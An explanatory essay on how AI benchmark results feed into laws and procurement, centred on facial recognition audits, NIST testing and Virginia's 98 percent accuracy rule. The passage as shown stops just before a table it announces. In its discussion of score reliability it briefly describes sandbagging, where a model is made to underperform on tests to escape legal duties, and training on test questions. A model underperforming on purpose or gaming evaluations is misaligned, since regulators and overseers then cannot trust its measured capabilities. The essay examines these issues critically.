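# How benchmark papers shape regulation and procurement of safety-critical AI

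## What benchmarks are and how their results reach laws and contracts

Governments increasingly use test results to decide which AI systems people may sell, buy or use. For example, the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* allowed campus police to use only facial recognition software that had scored "at least 98 percent true positives" in a test by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory. The rule ran until July 1, 2026, and the Code's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* required the same score for software used by the State Police.

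Researchers design most AI tests to find out which system does better on a set task. Legislators and public buyers want to know whether a product is good enough for a particular use by particular people. A system can outperform the others on a test and still not be good enough for that use. This matters most where mistakes can injure people or deprive them of their liberty, as with facial recognition, driverless cars and large language models (the systems behind chatbots).

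### Benchmarks, audits, official tests and standards

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, add that the items represent some task or ability, and that a community of researchers has usually adopted them as a shared framework. MMLU, one of the best known, has nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and a language model's score is the share it answers correctly. People can accept that the score was calculated correctly and still dispute the interpretation that it represents something like general knowledge. A benchmark paper is a research publication that introduces a benchmark, as Dan Hendrycks and colleagues' 2020 paper did with MMLU, or reports systems' results on one.

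An audit tests particular deployed products and is usually done by outsiders who suspect a fault. One example is Gender Shades, a 2018 study of how often three companies' products misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women. An official test is one run by a government body or a national measurement laboratory. In NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test, which the Virginia law refers to, companies submit their algorithms and NIST runs them on its own collections of images.

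*What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) notes that the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) built a framework for testing language models that includes both MMLU and GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Adoption by a government does not fix a benchmark's weaknesses. The paper scored 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria of good practice. On usability, which covered implementation, documentation and maintenance, GPQA got 10.9 out of 15 and MMLU got 5.0, the lowest score of the 24.

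A standard is a published technical rule that a recognised standards body has agreed through its own procedure. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, stress that a standard rests on consensus among experts in the subject. They argue that companies and officials now talk about AI evaluations as if they were standards, which gives the evaluations the authority of expert consensus when there was none. Often the company selling the system also helped to design the test. This complaint applies less to NIST's face recognition test, since NIST doesn't sell face recognition software. But that test is not a standard either, despite the agency's name. NIST reports the scores without setting a pass mark, and Virginia's legislators chose the 98 percent figure.

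### False positives, false negatives and thresholds

A face recognition system gives each pair of images a similarity score and reports a possible match when the score is above a threshold, which the vendor or the user can set. Verification (1:1) checks whether two images show the same person, as a passport gate does. Identification (1:N) searches a database of faces for the person in one image, as the police do with a picture from a security camera.

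In a hypothetical example, a police force runs 200 searches of a database, each for the person in a picture. In 100 of the searches, that person is in the database. In the other 100, the person is not, so any match the system reports is wrong.

| Threshold | Person in database: found | Person in database: missed (false negatives) | Person not in database: wrong match (false positives) |
|---|---|---|---|
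| 0.80 | 98 of 100 | 2 | 30 of 100 |
| 0.90 | 90 of 100 | 10 | 4 of 100 |

A false negative is a true match that the system misses, and a false positive is a match it reports for the wrong person. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. At a threshold of 0.80, the system finds 98 percent of the people it should find, and that figure would be the same whether it produced 3 false positives or 60.

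The share of matches that are wrong also depends on how many of the people searched for are in the database. If the force runs 1,000 searches and only 100 are for people in the database, the threshold of 0.80 gives 98 correct matches and 270 wrong ones. Nearly three quarters of the reported matches are then wrong, although the software is as accurate as before.

The arrest of Robert Williams of Michigan was the first publicly known wrongful arrest from police misuse of facial recognition. Detroit police sent images from a shop's security footage to the Michigan State Police, whose system returned an expired driver's licence photo of Williams as a possible match. The match was a false positive, since Williams had been nowhere near the shop, according to the Royal Examiner.

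### Five routes from a result to a decision

The simplest route is to cite a benchmark result as evidence of a problem, whether in a hearing, a law's preamble or a lawsuit. Joy Buolamwini, who led the Gender Shades study, testified about its findings before a committee of the US House of Representatives in May 2019. A result cited this way is one argument among several, and legislators can discount it.

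Officials have less discretion once a legislature or buyer makes a benchmark result a minimum requirement. According to the Security Industry Association's *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022), Virginia was the first state to require a NIST evaluation for police facial recognition. A 2025 purchasing specification from the Virginia Department of General Services repeats the statute's 98 percent rule almost word for word. A purchasing officer applying such a rule looks up a number, since any weighing of evidence took place when legislators chose the minimum.

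Third, a law or contract can refer to a technical standard that fixes how the test must run. The 2017 edition of NIST's Digital Identity Guidelines, written for US federal agencies, recommends that biometric systems resist at least 90 percent of spoofing attempts, such as those using a mask or a photograph held up to the camera. It refers agencies to ISO/IEC 30107-3, an international standard, for the test method.

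Benchmark results can also trigger extra duties. Under the EU's AI Act, as Eriksson and colleagues describe it, benchmarks help determine which general-purpose AI models count as posing systemic risk, and the companies behind those models take on additional obligations. The incentive is the opposite of the one in Virginia, where a face recognition vendor wanted a high score because it made a sale possible. A language model developer may face more paperwork and scrutiny after a high score.

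Some results exist only because a law requires testing. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to have their algorithms checked regularly, and Eriksson and colleagues expect benchmarks to play a central part in those checks. A single statute can also use several routes, as Virginia's did when it combined its minimum score with a requirement that approved vendors submit new NIST results every year.

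### Counting citations of AI research in policy documents

Several research groups have tried to measure how much research reaches policy by counting citations. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for AI in *How does scientific research influence policymaking?*, using nearly 10,000 AI policy documents and more than 1.6 million links from those documents to research articles. They called a link direct when the policy document cites the article itself, and indirect when it cites another policy document that cites the article. They also recorded whether more than one path connected the document to the article.

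Cao and colleagues report that about 6 percent of the links were direct and 94 percent indirect. Roughly half of all links had more than one path. Indirect links often passed through intergovernmental organisations. Documents from the EU and from such organisations tended to cite research indirectly, while those from national governments such as Spain's and Singapore's were more likely to cite it directly.

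The 94 percent figure probably overstates influence. A policy document that cites one long report picks up an indirect link to everything in that report's bibliography, including articles that nobody who worked on the policy document opened. The figure does suggest that officials get a good deal of research second-hand. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (2026) supports this, reporting that government bodies cite think tanks more than any other source for science-based policy information in 13 of 17 issue areas. Getting benchmark results second-hand is a hazard, because an intermediary can easily repeat a score and leave out how the test worked.

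Zhang (2025), in *Internal and External Impacts of Natural Language Processing Papers*, studied papers from three leading conferences on language processing between 1979 and 2024. Zhang matched 21,104 papers to a citation database and found 1,223 citations to them from policy documents, about one for every 17 papers, and 20,218 from patents. Zhang then used a language model to sort the papers into 25 topics, and divided each topic's average number of policy citations per paper by the average across all papers.

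Papers on ethics, bias and fairness ranked first in policy documents and last in patents. "Resources and Evaluation", the topic that would include most benchmark papers, also scored above average in policy documents. This topic is the closest these studies come to a count of benchmark papers, but it is a rough measure because it also includes datasets that nobody uses as a test and excludes research on faces and driving.

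Policy documents cite little computer science. *Science cited in policy documents* (Fang, Dudek and colleagues, 2024) checked over 18 million publications from 2010 to 2019 against Overton, a large index of policy documents. Policy documents had cited 3.9 percent of the publications at least once. The share was 12.34 percent in the social sciences and humanities and 0.93 percent in mathematics and computer science. It was about 0.4 percent (5,238 of 1,226,112) for conference papers, the usual way to publish AI research.

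Citations also came slowly. By June 2020, policy documents had cited 6.47 percent of the publications from 2010 but only 0.78 percent of those from 2019. AI benchmarks can become obsolete before policy documents cite them, because once models reach near-perfect scores, the test can no longer be used to compare those models.

None of these studies looks specifically at benchmark papers. *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* (2024) traced the uptake of responsible AI papers in patents and software, and left the overlap with policy to later work.

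Even a perfect count of references would miss a lot. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found scholarly references in only 7.7 percent of the 17.5 million documents in Overton. References can also mislead. In clinical guidelines for diabetes, *From Evidence to Impact* found pervasive use of both "hidden citations", where the text credits research without a formal reference, and "token citations", where a reference appears but the text never uses it.

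Counting citations works even less well for laws. The facial recognition sections of Virginia's code specify a NIST test and a score but cite no research paper, so a citation count would miss one of the clearest cases of influence. A law can set a minimum score, a trigger or a duty to test without citing research. Tracing a result's influence therefore requires following it from the test report into the statute or contract.

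### From score to decision in six premises

An official who goes from "the system scored 98 percent" to "the police may buy it" relies on six premises, usually without stating them:

1. The test measures the task that the rule or contract concerns.
2. The tested version and settings are those in use.
3. The score comes with the right comparison and rests on enough data.
4. The score predicts what happens in use.
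5. The score stays informative once a decision depends on it.
6. The pass mark reflects a defensible choice between wrong approvals and wrong refusals.

The first premise concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. Abdu and Jacobs give the example of GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that made headlines in 2023 for passing the bar exam, which is a different task from practising law.

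In face recognition, the mismatch between test and use can be less obvious. A system that wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons is excellent for a passport gate. But if police use it to search a database of a million strangers, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one wrong match is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63 percent. The verification score is accurate, but police can learn very little from it until someone does this calculation.

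The premise that the version and settings tested are the ones in use can fail without anyone noticing. In the invented example above, a vendor could score its 98 percent at a threshold of 0.80 and the police could run the software at 0.90, where it finds 90 percent. Companies also update their products after a test. The remedy is to rerun the test on the version in use, but Reuel and colleagues found that 17 of their 24 benchmarks lacked easy-to-run scripts for replicating the original results.

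A score also needs a baseline for comparison. For a driverless car this is usually a human driver, and the comparison depends on which drivers and which roads are used. Chance also affects whether a system passes. Suppose a system's true detection rate for people is 97.5 percent and the pass mark is 98 percent. It will pass a test of 1,000 images by luck about 18 percent of the time, but it will almost never pass a test of 100,000. Most of the benchmarks that Reuel and colleagues examined gave users no way to tell a real difference between two systems from this kind of noise.

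Even if a benchmark's task, settings and statistics are sound, its score may not predict what happens in use, because photographs are darker than the test images or because people act on the output in ways the test left out. In the Williams case, the software returned a possible match, and police officers made an arrest based on it. A test of the algorithm alone cannot measure how officers act on a match.

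The fifth premise is that a score stays informative once a decision depends on it, even though developers then have an incentive to influence the score. Developers can train a model on the test questions, by accident or on purpose, so that the score partly measures memory. Eriksson and colleagues also discuss "sandbagging", in which developers make a model underperform on a test. Developers have a clear incentive to do this where a high score triggers legal duties. Even when no law is involved, they can face pressure to score high. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing for a high score on ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark.

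Testing cannot establish the last premise. In the example, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 prevents 26 wrong matches in every 100 searches of the second kind, but loses 8 right matches in every 100 of the first. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the police do with a match, and on how much worse it is to arrest an innocent person than to miss a guilty one. A pass mark based only on true positives fixes this trade-off unintentionally. If it were set at 98 percent, the system would pass at 0.80 and fail at 0.90, even though it produces far fewer wrong matches at 0.90.

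### Over-weighted and under-weighted results

A decision over-weights a result when it relies on the result for a claim that the test's design cannot support. Such a decision depends on at least one of the premises being true when it is false or when the test gives no reason to believe it. For example, a police force would over-weight a passport-gate score if it bought search software because of that score, since the test did not measure how well the software searches.

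A decision-maker under-weights a relevant result if they had it or could have had it, and neither acted on it nor answered it. A result is relevant when the premises hold well enough for some claim that matters to the decision. An answer can be brief. For example, a regulator who has read an audit can answer it by explaining that the vendor has since replaced the faulty version, so the tested version is no longer in use. If the regulator never read the audit, they under-weighted it even if the vendor did replace the product.

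How many premises a decision needs depends on the claim. Showing that a product fails on certain faces requires a sound test of the right product, but no pass mark. Approving the product for police searches requires all six premises. An agency can therefore rely too heavily on a test report as proof that a system is safe while ignoring a warning in the same report. Giving a study too much weight also doesn't necessarily make a decision wrong. For example, a city could have good reasons to ban facial recognition but defend the ban with a study of a different task.

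## Does the test measure the regulated task? Gender Shades and facial recognition bans

Psychologists developed the concept of construct validity to assess tests of qualities, such as intelligence, that nobody can observe directly. It applies to a particular interpretation of a score, so the same score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another.

A regulator can check construct validity by comparing the tested task with the task the law regulates. If they differ, the regulator needs further evidence that systems which do badly on the first also do badly on the second. Gender Shades is a useful case because the study was careful and found large differences, and people then cited it in debates about a task it had not tested.

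### What Gender Shades tested

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested software that classifies a person as male or female from a single photograph of their face. They first examined existing test sets. In IJB-A, a set of public figures' faces that NIST released in 2015, only 4.4 percent of the people were darker-skinned women. A system could misclassify all of them and still score over 95 percent.

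Gender Shades therefore introduced its own set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, built from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. The countries were chosen for the high share of women in their parliaments and their range of skin colours. A dermatologist gave the definitive skin type labels on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge skin cancer risk. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 percent of the new set.

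In April and May 2017, Gender Shades ran the portraits through commercial services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a brand of the Chinese company Megvii. The table gives the percentage of faces whose sex each service got wrong.

| Service | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
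| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

IBM's figures correspond to mistakes on about 94 of 271 darker-skinned women and about one of 385 lighter-skinned men, a gap too large to be explained by chance.

Photo quality might have explained the gap in error rates, since the European portraits tended to have higher resolution than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this using only the South African portraits, which were consistent and showed 91 lighter-skinned and 346 darker-skinned members. The error rates for darker-skinned women were 23.8 percent for Microsoft, 36.0 percent for Face++ and 33.1 percent for IBM, and Microsoft made no mistakes on the other South African members. The researchers did not conclude that skin colour itself was the cause, because darker skin might go along with face shapes, or with ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that were rare in the companies'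 training data.

Gender Shades did not measure whether software could tell one person from another. Buolamwini and Gebru wrote that further work should find out whether the gaps persist in other tasks, including identification and verification. The university's press office went further, writing in MIT News that the same types of bias "probably afflict the programs' performance on other tasks, too".

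### The follow-up audit

The researchers sent their results to the three companies in December 2017, before publication, and all three released new versions within months. In August 2018 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the portraits through the services again. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percent at Microsoft, from 34.5 to 4.1 percent at Face++ and from 34.7 to 17.0 percent at IBM. They also tested software from two companies that the first study had left out, Amazon and a smaller firm, Kairos. Amazon's software misclassified 31.4 percent of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5 percent, while neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men.

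This suggests that naming companies makes them fix their products, but nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored in 2017, so their rate of improvement is unknown. "Gender Shades" also contained enough information for a company to rebuild the test set and tune its software to it. Results also depended heavily on settings. IBM's own replication reported an error rate of 3.46 percent for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what the audit found, because IBM counted only the answers in which its software had over 99 percent confidence.

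Amazon objected that the audit had tested the wrong function. Its cloud computing division, AWS, said that the researchers had not used its recommended facial recognition features or disclosed their confidence levels, and that it could not reproduce the results. According to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*, Buolamwini answered that every system that analyses faces needs checking for harmful bias. Amazon was right that the audit could not show how often its software would match the wrong person. Buolamwini's reply is a good reason to test recognition as well, but it is not evidence of what such a test would find.

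### The ACLU's test on members of Congress

The Northern California branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had already tested the recognition function of Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service, in July 2018. It loaded 25,000 arrest photos into the service and searched them for every member of Congress. Snow (2018) reported in *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* that the test cost $12.33. People of colour made up about 20 percent of Congress but nearly 40 percent of the 28 false matches, or 11 people. If race made no difference, 11 or more would occur by chance about 1.5 percent of the time, so the result is evidence of a racial difference but gives little information about its size.

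This time Amazon objected that the ACLU had left the confidence threshold at the default of 80 percent. Wood (2018), in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*, accepted that default for general uses but recommended 99 percent for law enforcement, with matches serving as one input among others. Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) reported that an Amazon spokesperson had given a different figure, 95 percent or higher. Amazon also reran the test with a larger set of photos and reported that misidentifications fell to zero. But a misidentification rate doesn't count the additional true matches that a system misses when the threshold is raised.

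The ACLU replied that Amazon gave every Rekognition customer the same 80 percent default without asking how they would use the software, and that Amazon's website used 80 percent in an example of verifying users by their faces.

Settling this requires knowing how the police used the software. An Oregon sheriff's office that used Rekognition told reporters, in a statement quoted by Biometric Update, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold," so neither 80 nor 99 percent describes its use. Police software without a threshold typically returns a fixed number of the most similar faces for every search, even when the person is not in the database. Every such search produces wrong candidates, and the outcome depends on the officer who reviews them. The ACLU's test was sound evidence that Amazon sold a product whose default setting produced false matches, but it could not show how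 often a police force would pursue the wrong person.

### What cities, Congress and companies used the results to prove

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first US city to bar its own departments from using facial recognition. The ordinance's opening findings, in the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code- Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019), cite no study or error rate. They say the danger to civil rights and civil liberties outweighs the technology's "purported benefits" and warn of continuous government monitoring. They also predict that the technology will worsen racial injustice, which could refer to errors or to whom the police choose to watch. Matt Cagle, an ACLU lawyer who helped draft the law, pointed to the technology's use in China to track and control people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition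 technology tools* (2019). The ACLU of Northern California's *Model Legislation for a Ban on Facial Recognition (or Other Surveillance Technology)* offered other cities a nearly identical opening finding.

In *Adopt an Ordinance Amending Berkeley Municipal Code Chapter 2.99*, Berkeley councillors Harrison and Davila (2019) cited the 28 false matches in the ACLU's test but warned colleagues against treating them as "merely an engineering or temporary problem". They objected mainly on constitutional grounds, arguing that facial recognition lets a government search everybody at once, without the warrants and judges that the Fourth Amendment requires, and that it would discourage people from protesting.

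The clearest case of a politician using Gender Shades as evidence about identification comes from Oakland. The council president, Rebecca Kaplan, said that facial recognition "disproportionately misidentifies darker-skinned women" and gave its error rate as up to 34.7 percent, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Oakland City Council committee to discuss ban on facial recognition technology* (2019). That figure is how often IBM's software mistook a darker-skinned woman for a man, so Kaplan treated the study as stronger evidence about identification than it was. Her other arguments for a ban, which concerned privacy, free speech and the persecution of Muslims in China, didn't depend on the figure.

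Better scores do not address the surveillance argument that San Francisco and Berkeley relied on. A system that never matches the wrong person would be better at tracking protesters, and the ACLU had told Amazon that changing the threshold might make the danger worse. The EFF (Electronic Frontier Foundation), a digital rights group, argued similarly about Oakland that errors made the problem worse, but government use would threaten privacy and free speech even if manufacturers eliminated the errors. A vendor with an excellent NIST score can fairly ask Oakland to drop one of its reasons for the ban, but the score does not rebut San Francisco's main reason.

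In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, Buolamwini (2019) asked the House oversight committee for a moratorium on new police use of the technology until safeguards were in place. She labelled her chart of the Gender Shades results as gender classification and explained that recognition is one of several facial analysis tasks. As evidence of recognition errors, she cited individual cases of false accusation, and she noted that no law required the police to publish performance figures. She used the study more carefully than Kaplan did. Her argument for a moratorium was that nobody had shown the technology to be safe for police use, and a gender classification result can add to that doubt without being treated as a misidentification rate.

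Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited the study in letters to the FBI and two other federal agencies about police facial recognition. The ACLU's test falsely matched 28 members of Congress, including Senator Ed Markey, who wrote to Amazon with questions the same day and later co-sponsored a bill to bar federal agencies from using the technology. By then, over a dozen US cities had followed San Francisco's ban with their own, by the EFF's count.

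In June 2020, during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd, IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until Congress regulated the technology. The Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, lists these withdrawals under the study's impact in *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, but also credits Floyd's murder and growing opposition to surveillance. The study had been published more than two years earlier, so the protests probably determined the timing. Microsoft later announced that it would retire gender classification from its face service. The evidence links this decision much more closely to the study, which had tested that function.

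### NIST's test of recognition itself

The debate had lacked a large test of recognition until NIST published one in December 2019. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were US arrest photos, visa photos, photos from applications for immigration benefits, and photos of travellers at the border. NIST tested both verification and identification, and reported false positives and false negatives separately by sex, age, and race or country of birth.

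Most of the algorithms performed differently across groups, and false positives varied far more than false negatives. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 and sometimes by more than 100. If a threshold produces one wrong match in every 100,000 comparisons for one group, it produces one in every 1,000 for a group whose rate is 100 times higher.

On the immigration portraits, false positive rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms from China reversed the pattern for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matter. On US arrest photos, American Indians had the highest rates, and African Americans and Asians also had raised rates. In verification, women had two to five times as many false positives as men. Children and elderly people also had higher rates than middle-aged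 adults.

False negative rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three, and the pattern depended on the type of photograph. In arrest photos, which follow a photographic standard, Black people had the lowest false negative rates of any group, whereas someone extrapolating from Gender Shades to police databases would probably have expected them to have the highest. In the lower-quality border photos, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher false negative rates.

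The algorithms also differed widely from each other, with false negative rates ranging from below 0.5 percent to above 10 percent. NIST could detect no difference in false positives between groups for some identification algorithms, including ones from Idemia and NEC. It declined to average across algorithms because a police force normally buys only one, and compared doing so to averaging the temperatures in Montreal and Miami.

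Grother and colleagues wrote that Gender Shades and its follow-up "did not evaluate face recognition algorithms", although people had widely cited the studies against such algorithms. They explained that recognition works differently from classification, the task those studies tested. A classifier takes one image and picks from categories that its developers built in. A recognition system turns each image into a list of numbers and measures how similar two lists are, usually for people it has never seen before. They still thought the studies showed that a person's demographic group can have a sizeable effect on software that processes faces, and that developers differ a lot in how good their software is.

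NIST's own test is limited as evidence about policing. It used no images from surveillance cameras or the internet, and the algorithms were prototypes that vendors did not necessarily sell. Where police review a fixed list of candidates for every search, Grother and colleagues consider differences in the algorithm's false positives immaterial, because the human reviewer's performance is what matters. The 2019 figures describe that year's software, and NIST has continued testing since.

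### How much weight the study could bear

Industry's best argument is that if Gender Shades did not test recognition, and if some recognition algorithms show no detectable racial difference in false positives, then a city concerned about bias should require a good algorithm rather than ban them all. The Security Industry Association (2020), the trade group, cited a commentary in which Michael McLaughlin and Daniel Castro, of the think tank ITIF, interpreted NIST's data as showing that the best algorithms are "Neither Racist Nor Sexist". Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, made a related argument in *The Flawed Claims About Bias in Facial Recognition* (2022), attributing most of the disparities to technical problems that developers were already overcoming.

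Much of Baker's argument is right. NIST's results support part of the explanation, since false negatives, and the differences in them between groups, fell when the photographs were good. But the differences in false positives appeared even in high-quality images, and false positives are the errors that lead police to an innocent person. A fair algorithm also helps nobody unless the police buy it. NIST told system owners to know their own algorithm, and preferably to test it on their own images, because results for the best products are a poor guide to how an average one performs.

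Advocates also warned the House Oversight Committee in written testimony that narrow standards could become "checkbox certification", letting vendors call a product safe and fair whatever its use. Buolamwini, Gebru and Raji, who between them conducted Gender Shades and its follow-up, argued with colleagues that well-meant audits of facial processing can harm the groups they aim to protect (Raji, Gebru et al., 2020). For example, IBM tried to make its data more diverse by collecting photos from Flickr, whose users had never agreed to appear in a facial recognition dataset.

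People who quoted Gender Shades' error rates as rates of misidentification therefore gave the paper too much weight as evidence about police identification. NIST's later finding of higher false positive rates among women and African Americans does not justify those claims, because it came from a different test, the size of the effect depended on the algorithm, and Kaplan could not have known the result in June 2019.

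Gender Shades was a sound reason to demand official testing. It showed that major companies were selling face software with large faults that their overall accuracy figures hid, and this was enough to justify the demand. None of the three companies had published results for its gender classifier on existing benchmarks, and outsiders found the problem with 1,270 portraits. A reasonable official would want to know whether products that police use to find suspects had similar faults. NIST had been publishing some demographic results for verification since 2017, but it named the gender studies among the motives for its 2019 report, which was the first to measure such differences in identification.

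The report left buyers to decide how large a difference between groups is tolerable. Grother and colleagues noted that nobody had formally specified this for any use of biometrics.

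## A minimum score in law: Virginia's rule for police facial recognition

In a 2022 law, Virginia's legislators tried to set how accurate police facial recognition must be and how much its accuracy may differ between groups.

Local police in Virginia had been banned from using facial recognition since July 2021. According to the Security Industry Association, legislators passed the ban quickly during the pandemic and then worried about its effect on murder investigations in Northern Virginia. A retired police major told a committee that officers had used the technology in thousands of cases with no misidentifications. The new law replaced the ban with 14 permitted uses and a minimum score.

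The minimum of 98 percent applied to "one or more datasets relevant to the application", and the Code of Virginia also required "minimal performance variations" across race, skin tone, ethnicity and gender. It barred the State Police from using a match to establish probable cause for a warrant, and required them to write a model policy under which a second examiner confirms initial findings.

### How NIST runs the test

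NIST tests face recognition continuously. Each developer can enter a track once every four months by submitting compiled software, which NIST runs without seeing how it works. NIST keeps the test images private, so developers can't train on them. Grother, the computer scientist who administers the tests, says in the talk *Face Recognition* (2026) that they are free and open to developers worldwide, but are not a form of certification or procurement. Virginia's law names the Face Recognition Vendor Test, which has been called the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation since July 2023.

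In the 1:1 track, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that the algorithm wrongly matches a fixed share of photo pairs showing different people, such as 1 in 100,000, and then reports the share of same-person pairs it misses. The largest database in the 1:N track holds 12 million arrest photos. Singal (2026) reported in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* that in October 2026 NIST set a minimum 1:1 accuracy for new entrants to the 1:N track.

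### The 2026 results

Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026), a summary by one of the competing vendors, gives the 1:1 results as of October 19, 2026, when NIST listed 451 developers. The last two columns show the percentage of true pairs missed.

| Photos compared | Wrong matches allowed | Best | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest photos | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Arrest photos at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
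| Visa and border photos | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| Visa and border photos, heads at angles 45 degrees or more apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24 | 3.85 |
| Two border photos | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28 | 4.70 |
| Border and kiosk photos | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34 | 13.17 |

A 98 percent rule allows an algorithm to miss up to 2 percent of true matches. The median result meets that standard on three of the six comparisons. No algorithm meets it on photos from immigration kiosks, where people often look down at a touchscreen and the camera sometimes crops their faces. The rule is undemanding on easier photos. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported that one newcomer ranked 112th on border photos with a miss rate of 1.08 percent, so at least 112 algorithms met the minimum there.

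The leading search algorithms are also getting closer in accuracy, according to Singal (2026) in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French vendor, announced in August that its algorithm had achieved top performance in the 1:N test.

Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, noted in September that differences between groups remain. Grother cited a 2023 algorithm from the Slovak company Innovatrics. With the same threshold for everyone, it wrongly matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 pairs of Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65. Virginia's law did not mention age, which makes a big difference here.

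The law did not define "minimal" either. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists five draft measures of how much an algorithm's false positives vary, including the ratio of the worst group's rate to the best group's, and an algorithm can do well on one measure and badly on another. The choice between ratios and absolute differences matters most. Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* acknowledged that some false match rates in NIST's 2019 report were 100 times the baseline, but stressed that nearly all of them were still below 1 percent. Rates of 0.001 and 0.1 percent differ by a factor of 100 but by only about a tenth of a percentage point, so a vendor can accurately call the gap small and a critic can accurately call it large. The statute does not tell a purchasing officer which measure to use.

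### How the purchasing division applied the law

On June 30, 2025, the state's purchasing division sent police chiefs and sheriffs a list of approved algorithms and the rule for approving them. The Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025) required an algorithm to have at least 98 percent true positives on five datasets in the 1:1 test or on three datasets in the 1:N test. The directive repeated the word "minimal" for differences between groups and gave no number.

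The directive was stricter than the statute in requiring several datasets rather than one. But the statute required a dataset relevant to the application, and the directive did not specify which datasets counted, so a vendor could qualify on its best ones. In the October 2026 results, an algorithm can score very poorly on kiosk photos and still pass on the other five comparisons. The six comparisons use only four collections of photos, so the division presumably meant comparisons when it wrote "datasets".

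Police searches often begin with an image from a security camera, taken without the person's cooperation. NIST has a separate test for such images, Face in Video, which the directive did not use.

The rule also set no limit on false positives, although Grother had explained years earlier, in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018), that a single percentage cannot express an algorithm's accuracy. Vendors that qualified through NIST's 1:1 tables had still met some limit, because those tables hold false positives at a fixed level. The setting Virginia chose for the 1:N route has no such limit.

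### What "R=1, T=0" means

The approved list is labeled "R=1, T=0". R is the rank. An algorithm sorts the faces in the database by their similarity to the search image, and R=1 means that a search counts as a success only if the right person comes first. T is the similarity threshold, and T=0 means that the algorithm always returns candidates, with no minimum resemblance. NIST calls this setting "investigation" because it assumes that a person will review the results. When the threshold is above zero, NIST calls the task "identification", and the algorithm can return nothing.

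The miss rate at R=1, T=0 counts only searches for people who are in the database. When the person is not in the database, the top candidate is always wrong, so Grother put the algorithm's false alarm rate in this setting at 100 percent.

Suppose a police force runs 1,000 searches with an algorithm that scores 98 percent, which meets Virginia's minimum, and half the searches are for people who are not in the database. In the 500 searches for people who are in it, the algorithm ranks the right person first 490 times and the wrong person first 10 times. The other 500 searches all produce a wrong top candidate, so the force gets 490 right top candidates and 510 wrong ones.

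A perfect algorithm would only reduce the 510 wrong candidates to 500. If reviewers wrongly accept one in ten of the 510, 51 innocent people become leads. Halving the reviewers' error rate would spare about 25 of them, while a perfect algorithm would spare one. Virginia's requirement for a second examiner therefore probably protects innocent people more than a higher minimum score would.

Demographic comparisons have the same problem. At threshold zero, every group has a false positive rate of 100 percent, so an algorithm can appear to treat groups equally on the error that leads police to an innocent person. Differences appear only once someone sets a threshold above zero. In one of Grother's examples, a threshold meant to produce false positives in 1 of 500 searches produced them for East Asian women in about 1 of 16.

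The threshold also changes how many people the software finds. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification* (2023) reported results for the company's own algorithm in both settings. In the second column, the threshold limits false positives to 0.3 percent of searches for people who are not in the database.

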